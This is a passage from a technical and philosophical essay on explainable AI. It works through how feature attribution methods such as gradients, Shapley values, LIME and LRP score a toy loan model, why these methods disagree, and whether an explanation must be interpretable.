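An explanation in the tutorial's sense only lists the features that contributed to one decision, so it does not require anyone to read activations. But Montavon and colleagues do not define "contributed", and the word means something different in each method of explanation.

It isn't obvious whether a feature can contribute to a decision by counting against it. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu, and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor would want to see all three, so many methods give negative scores to features that lowered the output. The collection can also include the absence of something, such as a symptom the patient does not have.

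The definition covers one decision at a time because a feature's contribution can depend on the other features. In the loan model, 2a + 3bc, a long credit history adds 3 points for an applicant who has missed no payments and nothing for an applicant who has missed any. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a model that contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is −1 or 1 equally often. Raising X₁ raises the output when X₂ is 1 and lowers it by the same amount when X₂ is −1. The average effect of X₁ is therefore zero, although it affects almost every prediction.

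### Scores from gradients

Sensitivity analysis is the simplest method for a neural network. It squares the gradient of the output with respect to each feature:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

For the applicant with all three merits, the gradients are 2, 3 and 3, so the relevance scores are 4, 9 and 9. They add up to 22, which doesn't correspond to her score of 5. Montavon and colleagues point out that these numbers explain how the output would vary, not the output itself. For a picture of a car, they show what would raise or lower the model's score for "car". An applicant with none of the merits has no income, but income still gets a relevance of 4 because acquiring one would raise her score.

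Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value deals with this case:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A feature now counts only if it is present and changing it would change the model's output. The applicant with all three merits gets 2, 3 and 3. These add up to 8, although her score is 5, because the term 3bc counts in full for b and again for c. The feature scores do add up to the output when the function is piecewise linear and multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, as in a ReLU network without biases (constants added to the neurons' sums). The loan model doesn't meet this condition, since doubling all three inputs would raise its score from 5 to 16, not 10.

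The gradients of large networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score did. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. Another, integrated gradients, averages it along a straight line from a reference input x̃ to the actual input x:

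Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line)

If the reference is an applicant with no merits, the gradient for b rises steadily from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. The scores are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference.

The line passes through values between 0 and 1, which no applicant can have, and these values can affect the result. A programmer could replace 3bc with 3b²c without changing any applicant's score, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Integrated gradients would then assign 2 points to the long history and 1 to the payment record.

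### Shapley values and absent features

Shapley values use only whole features. Imagine adding the applicant's merits one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and recording how much each raises the score. Income always adds 2. Of the other two merits, whichever comes second adds 3 and the other adds nothing. Each comes second in half the orders, so the averages are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The general formula is

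Rᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. They are the only division that meets four conditions:

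- the shares add up to the whole;
- interchangeable players get equal shares;
- a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing;
- if two games are added together, so are the shares.

People often cite this uniqueness as a reason to prefer Shapley values, but the values are unique only for a given choice of v. Calculating them exactly also requires the output for every set of features, which means 8 sets for the loan model and about a million for a model with 20 features. The popular SHAP software therefore usually uses a sample of these sets.

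As with the missing patches of a photograph, the analyst has to decide what "absent" means. The calculation above replaced absent merits with 0. Suppose instead that we replace them with the values of randomly chosen applicants, and that half of all applicants have each merit, independently of the others. The average score is 1.75. The applicant's lead of 3.25 over the average divides into 1 for income and 1.125 for each of the other merits. The model, the applicant and the formula are the same, but income has moved from first place to last because she is now compared with the average applicant rather than with someone who has no merits.

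The choice of baseline matters even more for applicants who are refused. An applicant whose only merit is a steady income scores 2. With a baseline of zero for each merit, her Shapley values are 2, 0 and 0, so the explanation of her refusal lists only the one thing in her favour. With the average applicant as the baseline, her values are 1, −0.375 and −0.375, and the negative values are for the two merits she lacked.

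A third option is to fill in absent features with values that are likely given the features still present. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) tried this on a model with four strongly correlated features, only three of which affected the target. When they measured the effect of each feature on its own, all four got equally high scores, because each feature's value gives a lot of information about the others. Such scores may suit a scientist who wants to know which measurements are informative, but they would mislead someone checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature, since a feature can get a high score even if the model doesn't use it.

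Fumagalli and colleagues also classify methods by what they do with interactions, such as the term 3bc. A method can ignore an interaction, share it equally or count it in full for every feature involved. With zeros for absent merits, the three options give these scores:

| Treatment of 3bc | Method | Income | Long history | No missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Add each merit alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
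| Shared equally | Shapley values | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Counted in full | Remove each merit alone | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Removing one feature at a time is called occlusion, and here it gives the same scores as gradient times input. On real text, how a method treats interactions can change the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect on its own, yet its score was positive when it included a share of its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

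### LIME's local fit

For LIME, a feature's contribution is its weight in a simple formula. After switching words or patches off at random and recording the predictions, LIME looks for the linear formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here z is an altered input, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and D is its distance from the original. The weighting π gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and the width σ determines how quickly that weight falls with distance.

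The loan model has only eight input patterns, so LIME could try them all. If they all count equally, the best formula is

g = 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c − 0.75

The three weights are the same as the Shapley values, but the formula also has an intercept of −0.75, so it predicts 4.25 for an applicant who scores 5. The weights add up to her score here, but they don't always. For the rival model, whose score is 5abc, the same procedure gives each merit a weight of 1.25, and the formula predicts 2.5 instead of 5.

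Now suppose that nearby patterns get more weight, and that each missing merit multiplies a pattern's weight by w. The weights for b and c become 3/(1 + w), while the weight for income stays at 2. The weights for b and c are 1.5 each when w = 1 and 2.4 each when w = 1/4, and they approach 3 as w approaches 0. Income ranks first if w is above 1/2 and last if w is below 1/2. The applicant would not know that the ranking depended on w.

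In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a version of LIME for tables, which turns each number into a yes-or-no feature according to whether it falls in the same range as the original. When the model being explained is linear, LIME's weights are on average proportional to the gradient, so LIME finds features that matter. But some choices of width give an important feature a weight of zero. If the width is very small, nearly all the altered inputs that still count are in the same ranges as the original, so the fit is a constant.

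Most inputs have too many patterns to try them all. A photograph with 50 patches has about 10¹⁵. LIME therefore has to sample, and two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list instability among its five main problems. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's scores for the same input varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

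### Relevance propagation and conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a neural network's output score back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, until it reaches the input. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. If every neuron passes on exactly what it receives, the relevance scores of the input features add up to the output score. This property is called conservation.

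Take a single ReLU neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 1 and weights 1, 1 and −1. Its output is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. A common rule, α1β0, divides the output among the inputs that pushed it up, in proportion to how hard they pushed:

Rⱼ = (aⱼwⱼ⁺ / Σ aⱼwⱼ⁺) · R

Here R is the neuron's relevance, aⱼ is an input, and wⱼ⁺ is its weight if positive and 0 otherwise. The first two inputs contributed 1 and 2 to the sum, so they get one third and two thirds of the output, and the third input gets nothing. Another rule, α2β1, divides twice the output among the inputs that raised it and assigns the excess, as a negative amount, to those that lowered it.

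| Method | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α1β0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, α2β1 | 1.33 | 2.67 | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

All three methods conserve the output, but one scores the third input as irrelevant, another as mildly opposed, and another as opposed by as much as the whole output. Conservation is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic but doesn't show which scores are right. Montavon and colleagues choose between the rules largely by experience. α2β1 worked well on one image network, while α1β0 was more stable on a deeper one.

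LRP is fast because it needs only one pass back through the network. Samek and colleagues used it to produce 204 explanations per second for a standard image network, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. But LRP needs access to the network's layers, whereas occlusion works on a model you can only query over the internet.

### Larger features and shorter lists

A photograph can have over 100,000 relevance scores, far too many to read individually. If the scores are shares of a total, an analyst can add them up within groups. For example, adding the scores for red, green and blue gives one score per pixel. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that separately added up the scores inside and outside a box around an object, to measure how much a classifier relied on the surroundings.

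Pooling features can change which one appears to matter most. With Shapley values, income ranks first at 2 points, ahead of the credit history and the payment record at 1.5 each. If those two are pooled as "credit record", they get 3 points and rank above income. With gradient times input, the credit record would get 6 points, more than the entire score of 5.

The other way to shorten an explanation is to leave features out. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, LIME reports at most K features. It selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that reduces most weights to zero, then fits the formula again with those features. Suppose the lender allows one reason per applicant and all eight patterns count equally. The lasso selects income, which has the largest weight. Income is then the only reason the applicant receives, although it is the one merit that made no difference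 to her approval. The new formula is 2a + 0.75, which predicts 2.75 for her, but she scored 5.

If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the Shapley values for the decision itself are 0 for income and 0.5 for each of the other features.

### Testing for continuity

With so many definitions of contribution, researchers have looked for tests that could show which scores are better. One test is continuity. If two inputs are nearly the same and the model treats them nearly the same, their explanations should be similar too. Montavon and colleagues measure the worst violation as the largest value, over all pairs of inputs, of

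‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The top is the total change in the relevance scores and the bottom is the distance between the inputs.

The function max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two positive numbers. At (1.01, 1), gradient times input assigns all the relevance to x₁, with scores of 1.01 and 0. At (1, 1.01), it assigns all the relevance to x₂. The output is 1.01 at both points, but the explanation reverses. Sensitivity analysis also switches all the relevance from x₁ to x₂.

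Montavon and colleagues then build the function as a small network:

max(0, ½max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½max(0, x₁ + x₂))

With the α1β0 rule, the scores are 0.51 and 0.5 at the first point, and 0.5 and 0.51 at the second, so they change smoothly. Montavon and colleagues found a similar contrast when they moved a handwritten digit across a trained network's field of view. The gradient-based explanations varied strongly, while the LRP explanations were reasonably continuous.

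But LRP's result for max(x₁, x₂) depends on how the network computes the maximum. For positive inputs, the network max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) gives the same output. At (1.01, 1), the same LRP rule gives 0.01 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so nearly all the relevance goes to the smaller number. These scores are also continuous. Here LRP lacks the property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as implementation invariance, which means that models with the same outputs for every input get the same scores.

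It isn't clear that an explanation should always be continuous, either. The function really does switch from one input to the other at the point where they are equal, so an abrupt change may be more useful to a reader who wants to know which number determined the output. Continuity is most useful where a jump is probably noise, as with the digit.

### Testing by removal

Selectivity requires that the features with the highest scores affect the output most. The usual test, called pixel-flipping for images, is to remove features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and record the output after each removal. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation. The result is often reported as the area under the curve of recorded outputs, where a smaller area is better. For text, researchers remove a word by setting its embedding to zero.

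Interactions complicate the test even in the loan model. Removing features in order of their Shapley values, income first and then credit history, takes the score from 5 to 3 to 0. Gradient times input ranks history and payments above income, so the score goes from 5 to 2 and stays at 2 until income is removed. The first removal lowers the score more than it does in the Shapley order, but the area under the curve is larger. The best order is history, income, payments, with scores of 5, 2 and 0. Neither method would produce this order, because each gives history and payments equal attributions. Once the history is removed, the clean payment record adds nothing to the score, and a single ranking made at the start can't reflect that change.

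A more serious weakness is that removing features produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Samek and colleagues compared LRP, occlusion and integrated gradients on two image networks, filling in the removed pixels from their surroundings to avoid obvious gaps. The score initially fell by far the fastest when pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients. But in one photograph of a dog, the score had mostly collapsed after 10% of the pixels were replaced, while the dog still looked almost intact. Integrated gradients had highlighted pixels to which the network was highly sensitive, and changing them disrupted its prediction. A steep curve can therefore mean either that an explanation identified the evidence for "dog" or that it identified pixels where small changes can cause the network to make a mistake.

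Montavon and colleagues accept that the result depends on how one removes features, and recommend keeping the altered image as close as possible to real data. In their test on handwritten digits, they blacked out small patches, and LRP was more selective than the two gradient-based methods. Several of them had helped invent LRP, so it would be good for others to repeat such comparisons, and to try other ways of removing pixels. A later review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), concludes that tests of this kind have "severe limitations" as measures of faithfulness.

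### The disagreement study of 2022

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanations at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They typically compared which features appeared in the top five to ten, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought it pointless to compare the features' numerical scores, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities.

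The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. The strictest also requires each shared feature to have the same rank and sign. With k = 1, the feature agreement between Shapley values and gradient times input is zero for the loan applicant, because one ranks income first and the other ranks it last.

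They then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Some of the results were:

- For a neural network that rated defendants on seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants.
- For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
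- For photographs divided into patches, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, those from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model. Among the gradient methods tested on the data about defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

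Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7% of the time. Some gave reasons that had little to do with the case, such as preferring the more recent paper. The study is best known for finding that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to. That figure is 12 of the 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work, so it is better evidence that the confusion exists than of how common it is.

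### Why the methods disagree

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) later explained much of the disagreement by showing that eight popular methods all fit a linear formula to the model, but differ in where they fit it and how they measure the error. It found that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad use inputs slightly to either side of the original, while gradient times input and integrated gradients use versions scaled towards zero. The methods within each pair had agreed with each other in the earlier study. LIME, SHAP and occlusion all switch features off, but give different weights to the resulting patterns.

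Han and colleagues also proved that no such formula can be accurate everywhere unless the model is linear. However well a formula fits one neighbourhood of the input, there is another where its error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the closest linear function. They conclude that no explanation is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood. They propose that a method should at least be able to recover a linear model exactly. This check is sensible, but people mostly want explanations of nonlinear models.

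Some disagreement arises within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that occlusion can highlight different parts of a picture when the size of the grey square changes. Explanations can also differ between models when the method stays the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) studied models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. Models of the same type got similar explanations, but tree-based and linear models often got quite different ones. An explanation that is correct for one model may therefore be a poor guide to what predicts the outcome in general.

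*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on ranking features that carry nearly the same information, such as income and monthly salary. When the lender retrains its model, the new model may be equally good but rely more on salary where the old one relied more on income. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then have to change. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer.

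Other results limit what a reader can infer from a score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference. Suppose a model with one feature outputs 0 at the reference value and 5 for the applicant. Her feature must get a score of 5, whether increasing it further would raise or lower the output. For reasonably flexible models, the paper proves that such scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how changing a feature would affect the output. The plain gradient does better for very small changes, and for larger ones the paper recommends changing the feature and running the model again. Günther and colleagues likewise conclude that common local explanations are uninformative unless one can assume the model is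 fairly simple or stable.

These results make it usually unhelpful to ask which method is right, because two methods that disagree can both be correct if they measure different quantities. If they measure the same quantity, at least one of them has made an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone who publishes relevance scores also state the choices behind them, including the reference input and the meaning of an absent feature. For example, an applicant could check the statement "income added 2 points compared with an applicant who has none of the three merits", but whether "income was the most important factor" is true depends on a choice nobody has told her about.

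Herbinger and colleagues try to remove the disagreement between methods, which they trace to interactions between features and correlations among them. Their software divides the inputs into regions where both are small. In the loan model, it would be enough to separate applicants who have missed payments from those who haven't. For those who haven't, the score is 2a + 3b, so gradient times input, Shapley values, occlusion and an equally weighted linear fit all give 2 points to a steady income and 3 to a long history. The payment record is now the condition under which this list of contributions holds, instead of an item on it. This works well with one interaction, but a model with hundreds would probably need either more regions than anyone could read or regions so broad that the methods disagreed again.

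## Must an explanation be interpretable?

Although the methods disagree about the scores, the loan applicant can read them, because they concern her income, credit history and payment record. The tutorial's definition guarantees this by requiring an explanation's features to come from an interpretable domain. But defining the word this way doesn't justify the requirement, and some people use "explanation" broadly enough to cover a list of scores for x7, x12 and x30.

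### Rival uses of the two words

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) hold that explainable models are "interpretable by default" but that interpretable models are not always explainable. They judge an explanation by its interpretability, which is how well people can understand it, and its completeness, which is how accurately it describes the system's operation. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Explainable models need both qualities, but the most accurate descriptions are hard to understand, and the easiest to understand often have little predictive power. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want systems to offer more detailed descriptions alongside simple ones. They consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people can't understand.

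*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (2020), a survey of software that checks claims, also calls interpretations a prerequisite for explanations that people can read, but adds that the interpretations themselves need not be comprehensible. It calls a model interpretable if the model offers some mechanism for analysing its decisions, so the prerequisite is access to the model, not understandable features.

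Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes interpretable models from explanations. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. Researchers commonly use "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates one nobody can read, which Rudin thinks is misleading. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original never uses race. Rudin would call such a rule a summary of predictions. She thinks the reliable way to get a faithful explanation is to use an interpretable model, which supplies its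 own. Understandable features alone don't make an explanation faithful, since the rule about race is easy to understand but misdescribes how the original model works.

In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) draws on experimental psychology to argue that an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. The explanation of a refused loan might be that the formula 2a + 3bc came to 2, below the threshold of 3, and the interpretation that the applicant should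 try another lender. Such an explanation can be useless to the driver or the applicant, but a mechanic or developer has to understand it to repair anything.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a model interpretable if a person can understand its decisions from the model alone, and uses "explainability" for methods that present information the model does not show. Even an interpretable model can benefit from such methods. Leblanc's example is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that look very different when plotted but produce nearly the same regression line. Someone who reads the formula for the line can't tell which dataset it came from. Zhang and colleagues use "interpretability", "explainability" and "understandability" interchangeably, so in their usage every explainable model is interpretable by definition.

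Some researchers call interpretability a prerequisite for explainability. This is the same claim as Gilpin and colleagues' view that every explainable model is interpretable, though *GFGE* describes the two as reversed. The reverse claim would be that every interpretable model is explainable. *GFGE* attributes something close to that to the researchers who speak of a prerequisite, namely that transparent models can explain their outputs by default.

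The paper's own distinction, borrowed from research on knowledge management, is more helpful. It separates sense-reading (making sense of something) from sense-giving (giving an account of it to someone else). A developer makes sense of a model and writes an account for the applicant, who has to make sense of that account. Interpretability therefore matters at two points. A model can be uninterpretable even when the account of it is interpretable, as when LIME explains a text classifier that works on embeddings. The reverse can also happen, since relevance scores for a model's internal features may be mathematically sound but mean nothing to the person who receives them.

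### The argument for necessity

The model itself, then, doesn't have to be interpretable. The case for requiring an interpretable account is short:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to make someone understand a decision.
2. Nobody understands a decision through features they can't make sense of.
3. So an explanation must use interpretable features.

If a lender truthfully tells an applicant that "x12 and x30 together added 3 points", she still doesn't know why she got the loan. It seems natural to say that the lender hasn't explained the decision to her.

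The argument is incomplete, however, because its two premises show only that an explanation without interpretable features is a failure. To reach the conclusion, we also need to assume that a failed explanation isn't an explanation. But an unsuccessful treatment is still a treatment, and *GFGE* defines explainability as the capacity to give an account "intended to make an event or outcome understandable", which leaves room for accounts that don't succeed.

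### Explanation without understanding

The philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher reject that assumption in *What is Interpretability?* They apply four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a neural network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, the network agreed with experts 90% of the time.

| Account | What an explanation does | Ordinary example | The mammogram network |
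|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from a law and particular facts | A steel ball rolls because magnets attract such metals and someone has brought one close | The weights, the pixel values and the rule "choose the most probable class" entail the category |
| Inductive-statistical | Shows that a statistical law and particular facts make the event more probable | A patient has breast cancer and a gene mutation that raises the risk | The training procedure and data make accurate outputs probable |
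| Causal-mechanical | Traces causal processes and how they interact | Headphones cancel noise by adding an inverted sound wave | Signals pass between the network's nodes and combine |
| New mechanist | Shows how parts and their activities regularly produce the event | Ribosomes and other molecules build a protein | Nodes and layers turn an image into a category |

None of these accounts mentions an audience. A deduction is still a deduction if someone replaces one premise with a thousand that together imply it, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher conclude that making an explanation more complex never makes the event it explains less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. The added complexity makes the event harder to understand, but understanding depends partly on the person. On their view, understanding something requires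 having an explanation of it, but people can have explanations they don't understand.

On the deductive account, an explanation need not be interpretable, as the loan model shows. The values x7 = 1, x12 = 1 and x30 = 1, the formula 2·x7 + 3·x12·x30 and the threshold of 3 together imply that the lender approves the loan. This deduction is valid even if nobody knows what the columns stand for.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. If "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then there is always one. If it means a true text that someone can write down, he argues, it isn't always available. The philosopher Carl Hempel's deductive account requires a general law, and Páez objects that a list of weights is just a long conjunction of particular facts about one artefact. Causal accounts don't fit either, because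 the nodes of a network pass on numbers, and physical processes occur only in the hardware.

Páez is right that a network's weights are not a law in Hempel's sense, although a complete list of them, unlike an ordinary list of facts, determines the output for every possible input. He is less convincing when he argues that nobody can verify the weights because many different sets of weights would predict equally well. The training data may not single out one set, but the company that runs the network has the actual weights in a file.

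Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher left out a fifth account of explanation, Philip Kitcher's unificationist model. In this model, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws cover planets, tides and projectiles. By this standard, the mammogram network explains very little, whoever is reading, because it needs an enormous number of premises and covers only breast tissue. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that Kitcher's standard ranks whole sets of arguments, and that an argument from a poorly unified set may be a bad explanation but is still an explanation.

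Even if these objections succeed against the indefeasibility thesis, they don't support the argument that an explanation must be interpretable. Replacing x7 with "steady income" in the loan formula doesn't make the formula any more a law of nature or change how many cases it unifies. Páez and Prasetya give reasons to deny that a huge network's weights explain its output, but those reasons don't depend on whether a reader can understand the features.

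Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that an explanation needs some grounding in fact and that people must be able to grasp it. He says that answering "why this output?" by citing the entire model, its training process and all its training data would not be an explanation, because that is too much for anyone to grasp. Leaving things out or simplifying them makes an explanation easier to grasp but less true, so the two requirements conflict.

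But Räz requires only that people could grasp the explanation in principle, after scientific training or with guidance. If every recipient had to grasp it, whether something was an explanation would depend on the individual, perhaps even on their mood. The loan formula with unnamed columns probably meets Räz's standard, since people need only the missing documentation to understand it, but a network's full history does not.

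The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher count the list of weights as an explanation even though nobody understands it, whereas Räz says an explanation must be something that somebody can understand. Both sides would want the lender to produce something shorter. Prasetya, Erasmus and Brunet agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

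### Interpretation as a step between explanations

If an explanation can exist before anyone understands it, interpretation can come afterwards. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that an interpreter produces a clearer explanation and shows how it relates to the original.

They classify interpretations in several ways. A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the description of what it explains. For example, if a variable v turns out to stand for tissue that looks white on an X-ray, a total interpretation replaces v with those words throughout. A partial interpretation explains the same thing with different premises or a simpler derivation, such as a short proof in place of one that relies on a computer for some steps.

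An interpretation can also be local, meaning the new explanation covers only some of the original cases. For example, a network that computes the absolute value |x| computes x when x is positive.

Finally, the new explanation may approximate the old one or restate it exactly in another form. A developer can train a decision tree to imitate a network, and a small tree may be easy to follow. But a tree accurate enough to match a useful network tends to be very large, so it helps the reader little. Even an exact restatement may be hard to understand, just as a person may understand a sentence in English but not its translation.

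In this vocabulary, an explanation is interpretable if someone can turn it into a more understandable one. The loan formula with unnamed columns is interpretable, although the applicant can't understand it yet. The lender therefore has a practical reason to keep the exact formula, since it can be turned into different explanations for different people.

The scheme's weakness is that it doesn't specify what makes one explanation more understandable than another. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher leave this to psychology and theories of understanding. They also note that little justifies the common assumption that linear formulas and trees are always easier to understand, though some studies support it for short ones.

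### What a full list of parameters tells its reader

The claim that nobody understands a decision through features they can't make sense of seems safer than the claim about purpose. Gilpin and colleagues provide an extreme test case when they say that one can always give a "perfectly complete explanation" of a neural network by revealing all its parameters and mathematical operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters, and about 10 billion operations for each photograph. Reading one parameter per second without a break would take a person 19 months, and carrying out one operation per second would take over 300 years for a single photograph.

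A person could check the arithmetic in each step, but the list is long, and its steps concern internal activations that have no names. As the premise predicts, nobody who read it would understand why the network identified a dog.

The list is "perfectly complete" more in the information it contains than in what a reader can do with it. Gilpin and colleagues connect completeness with anticipating behaviour, but the obvious way to anticipate ResNet's behaviour from the list is to run it on a computer, which amounts to using ResNet again. The list also raises a difficulty for their rule that explainable models are interpretable by default. If the list counts as an explanation, then explanations don't have to be interpretable, even if explainable models do.

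An explanation may provide understanding even if its features are not interpretable. Suppose an auditor has the formula 2·x7 + 3·x12·x30 and the threshold of 3, but no documentation. She can work out that changing x12 from 1 to 0 would turn a particular approval into a refusal, and that changing x7 would make no difference. Páez suggests judging understanding by such abilities, including the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, the auditor understands quite well how the decision depends on the columns, though she doesn't know what they mean.

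She can't say whether the dependence is reasonable, because the formula would look the same if x12 recorded the applicant's religion. She also can't tell the applicant what to change. The premise is therefore false in general, but true of questions that connect the decision with the world outside the model, which are the ones an applicant is likely to have.

### Explanations that software can check

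Some researchers in formal verification, which uses software to prove properties of programs, look for explanations with a guarantee. A typical formal explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, however the other features change. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would lose the guarantee.

For the applicant with all three merits, the minimal set is a long credit history and no missed payments, because her income makes no difference to the approval. For an applicant whose only merit is a steady income, either the lack of a long history or the missed payment is enough on its own to guarantee a refusal. The second applicant therefore has two minimal explanations, and neither includes her income.

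Anyone can check this in the table of eight applicants. Checking it for a large network requires a program called a verifier, and for complex models researchers usually let the other features vary only within a limited range. *VeriX* (2022) points out that proving a property of a network, such as that small changes to an image never alter its label, does not show why the network chose that label. It therefore uses the verifier repeatedly to find the input features that account for the prediction. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that methods without such guarantees are inadequate for safety-critical systems.

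These results also count against Rudin's statement that "explanations must be wrong". She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. That is true of a second model meant to replace the first, but a statement about one decision, such as one naming the applicant's two decisive merits, can leave out most of the model and still be exactly right.

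A verifier would also accept "x12 = 1 and x30 = 1", because the proof doesn't depend on what the columns mean. An explanation can therefore be correct without using interpretable features. But the researchers who compute these explanations want people to read them. Bassan and Katz (2022) note in *Towards Formal XAI* that provably correct explanations can be overly complex, and they group features into bundles to make the explanations shorter and easier to interpret.

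Another line of research does without human readers more deliberately. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. A machine could check such an argument like a proof, but new information can overturn it. If half of all applicants have x12 = 1 and half have x30 = 1, a heuristic argument would estimate that a quarter have both and get the loan. Learning that the two columns usually agree would raise the estimate.

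The paper suggests that arguments of this kind may show "why" a model makes its predictions, and notes that some models may not work in a way that people can understand. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) makes the same case for networks that have no compact explanation a person could follow, even if a person could check each step. Researchers would still have to show that this proposal works on large networks. If it did, software could use the argument to estimate, for example, how often a model fails, without anyone understanding the model.

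One could reply that such an argument is evidence about the model and not an explanation, since it doesn't help anyone understand anything. That reply is consistent, but it makes interpretability a requirement by narrowing the meaning of "explanation", as the tutorial does. If an explanation is more broadly a correct account of how an output arose, it doesn't have to be interpretable. The loan formula with unnamed columns and the list of ResNet's operations are both explanations in this sense, but neither is interpretable.

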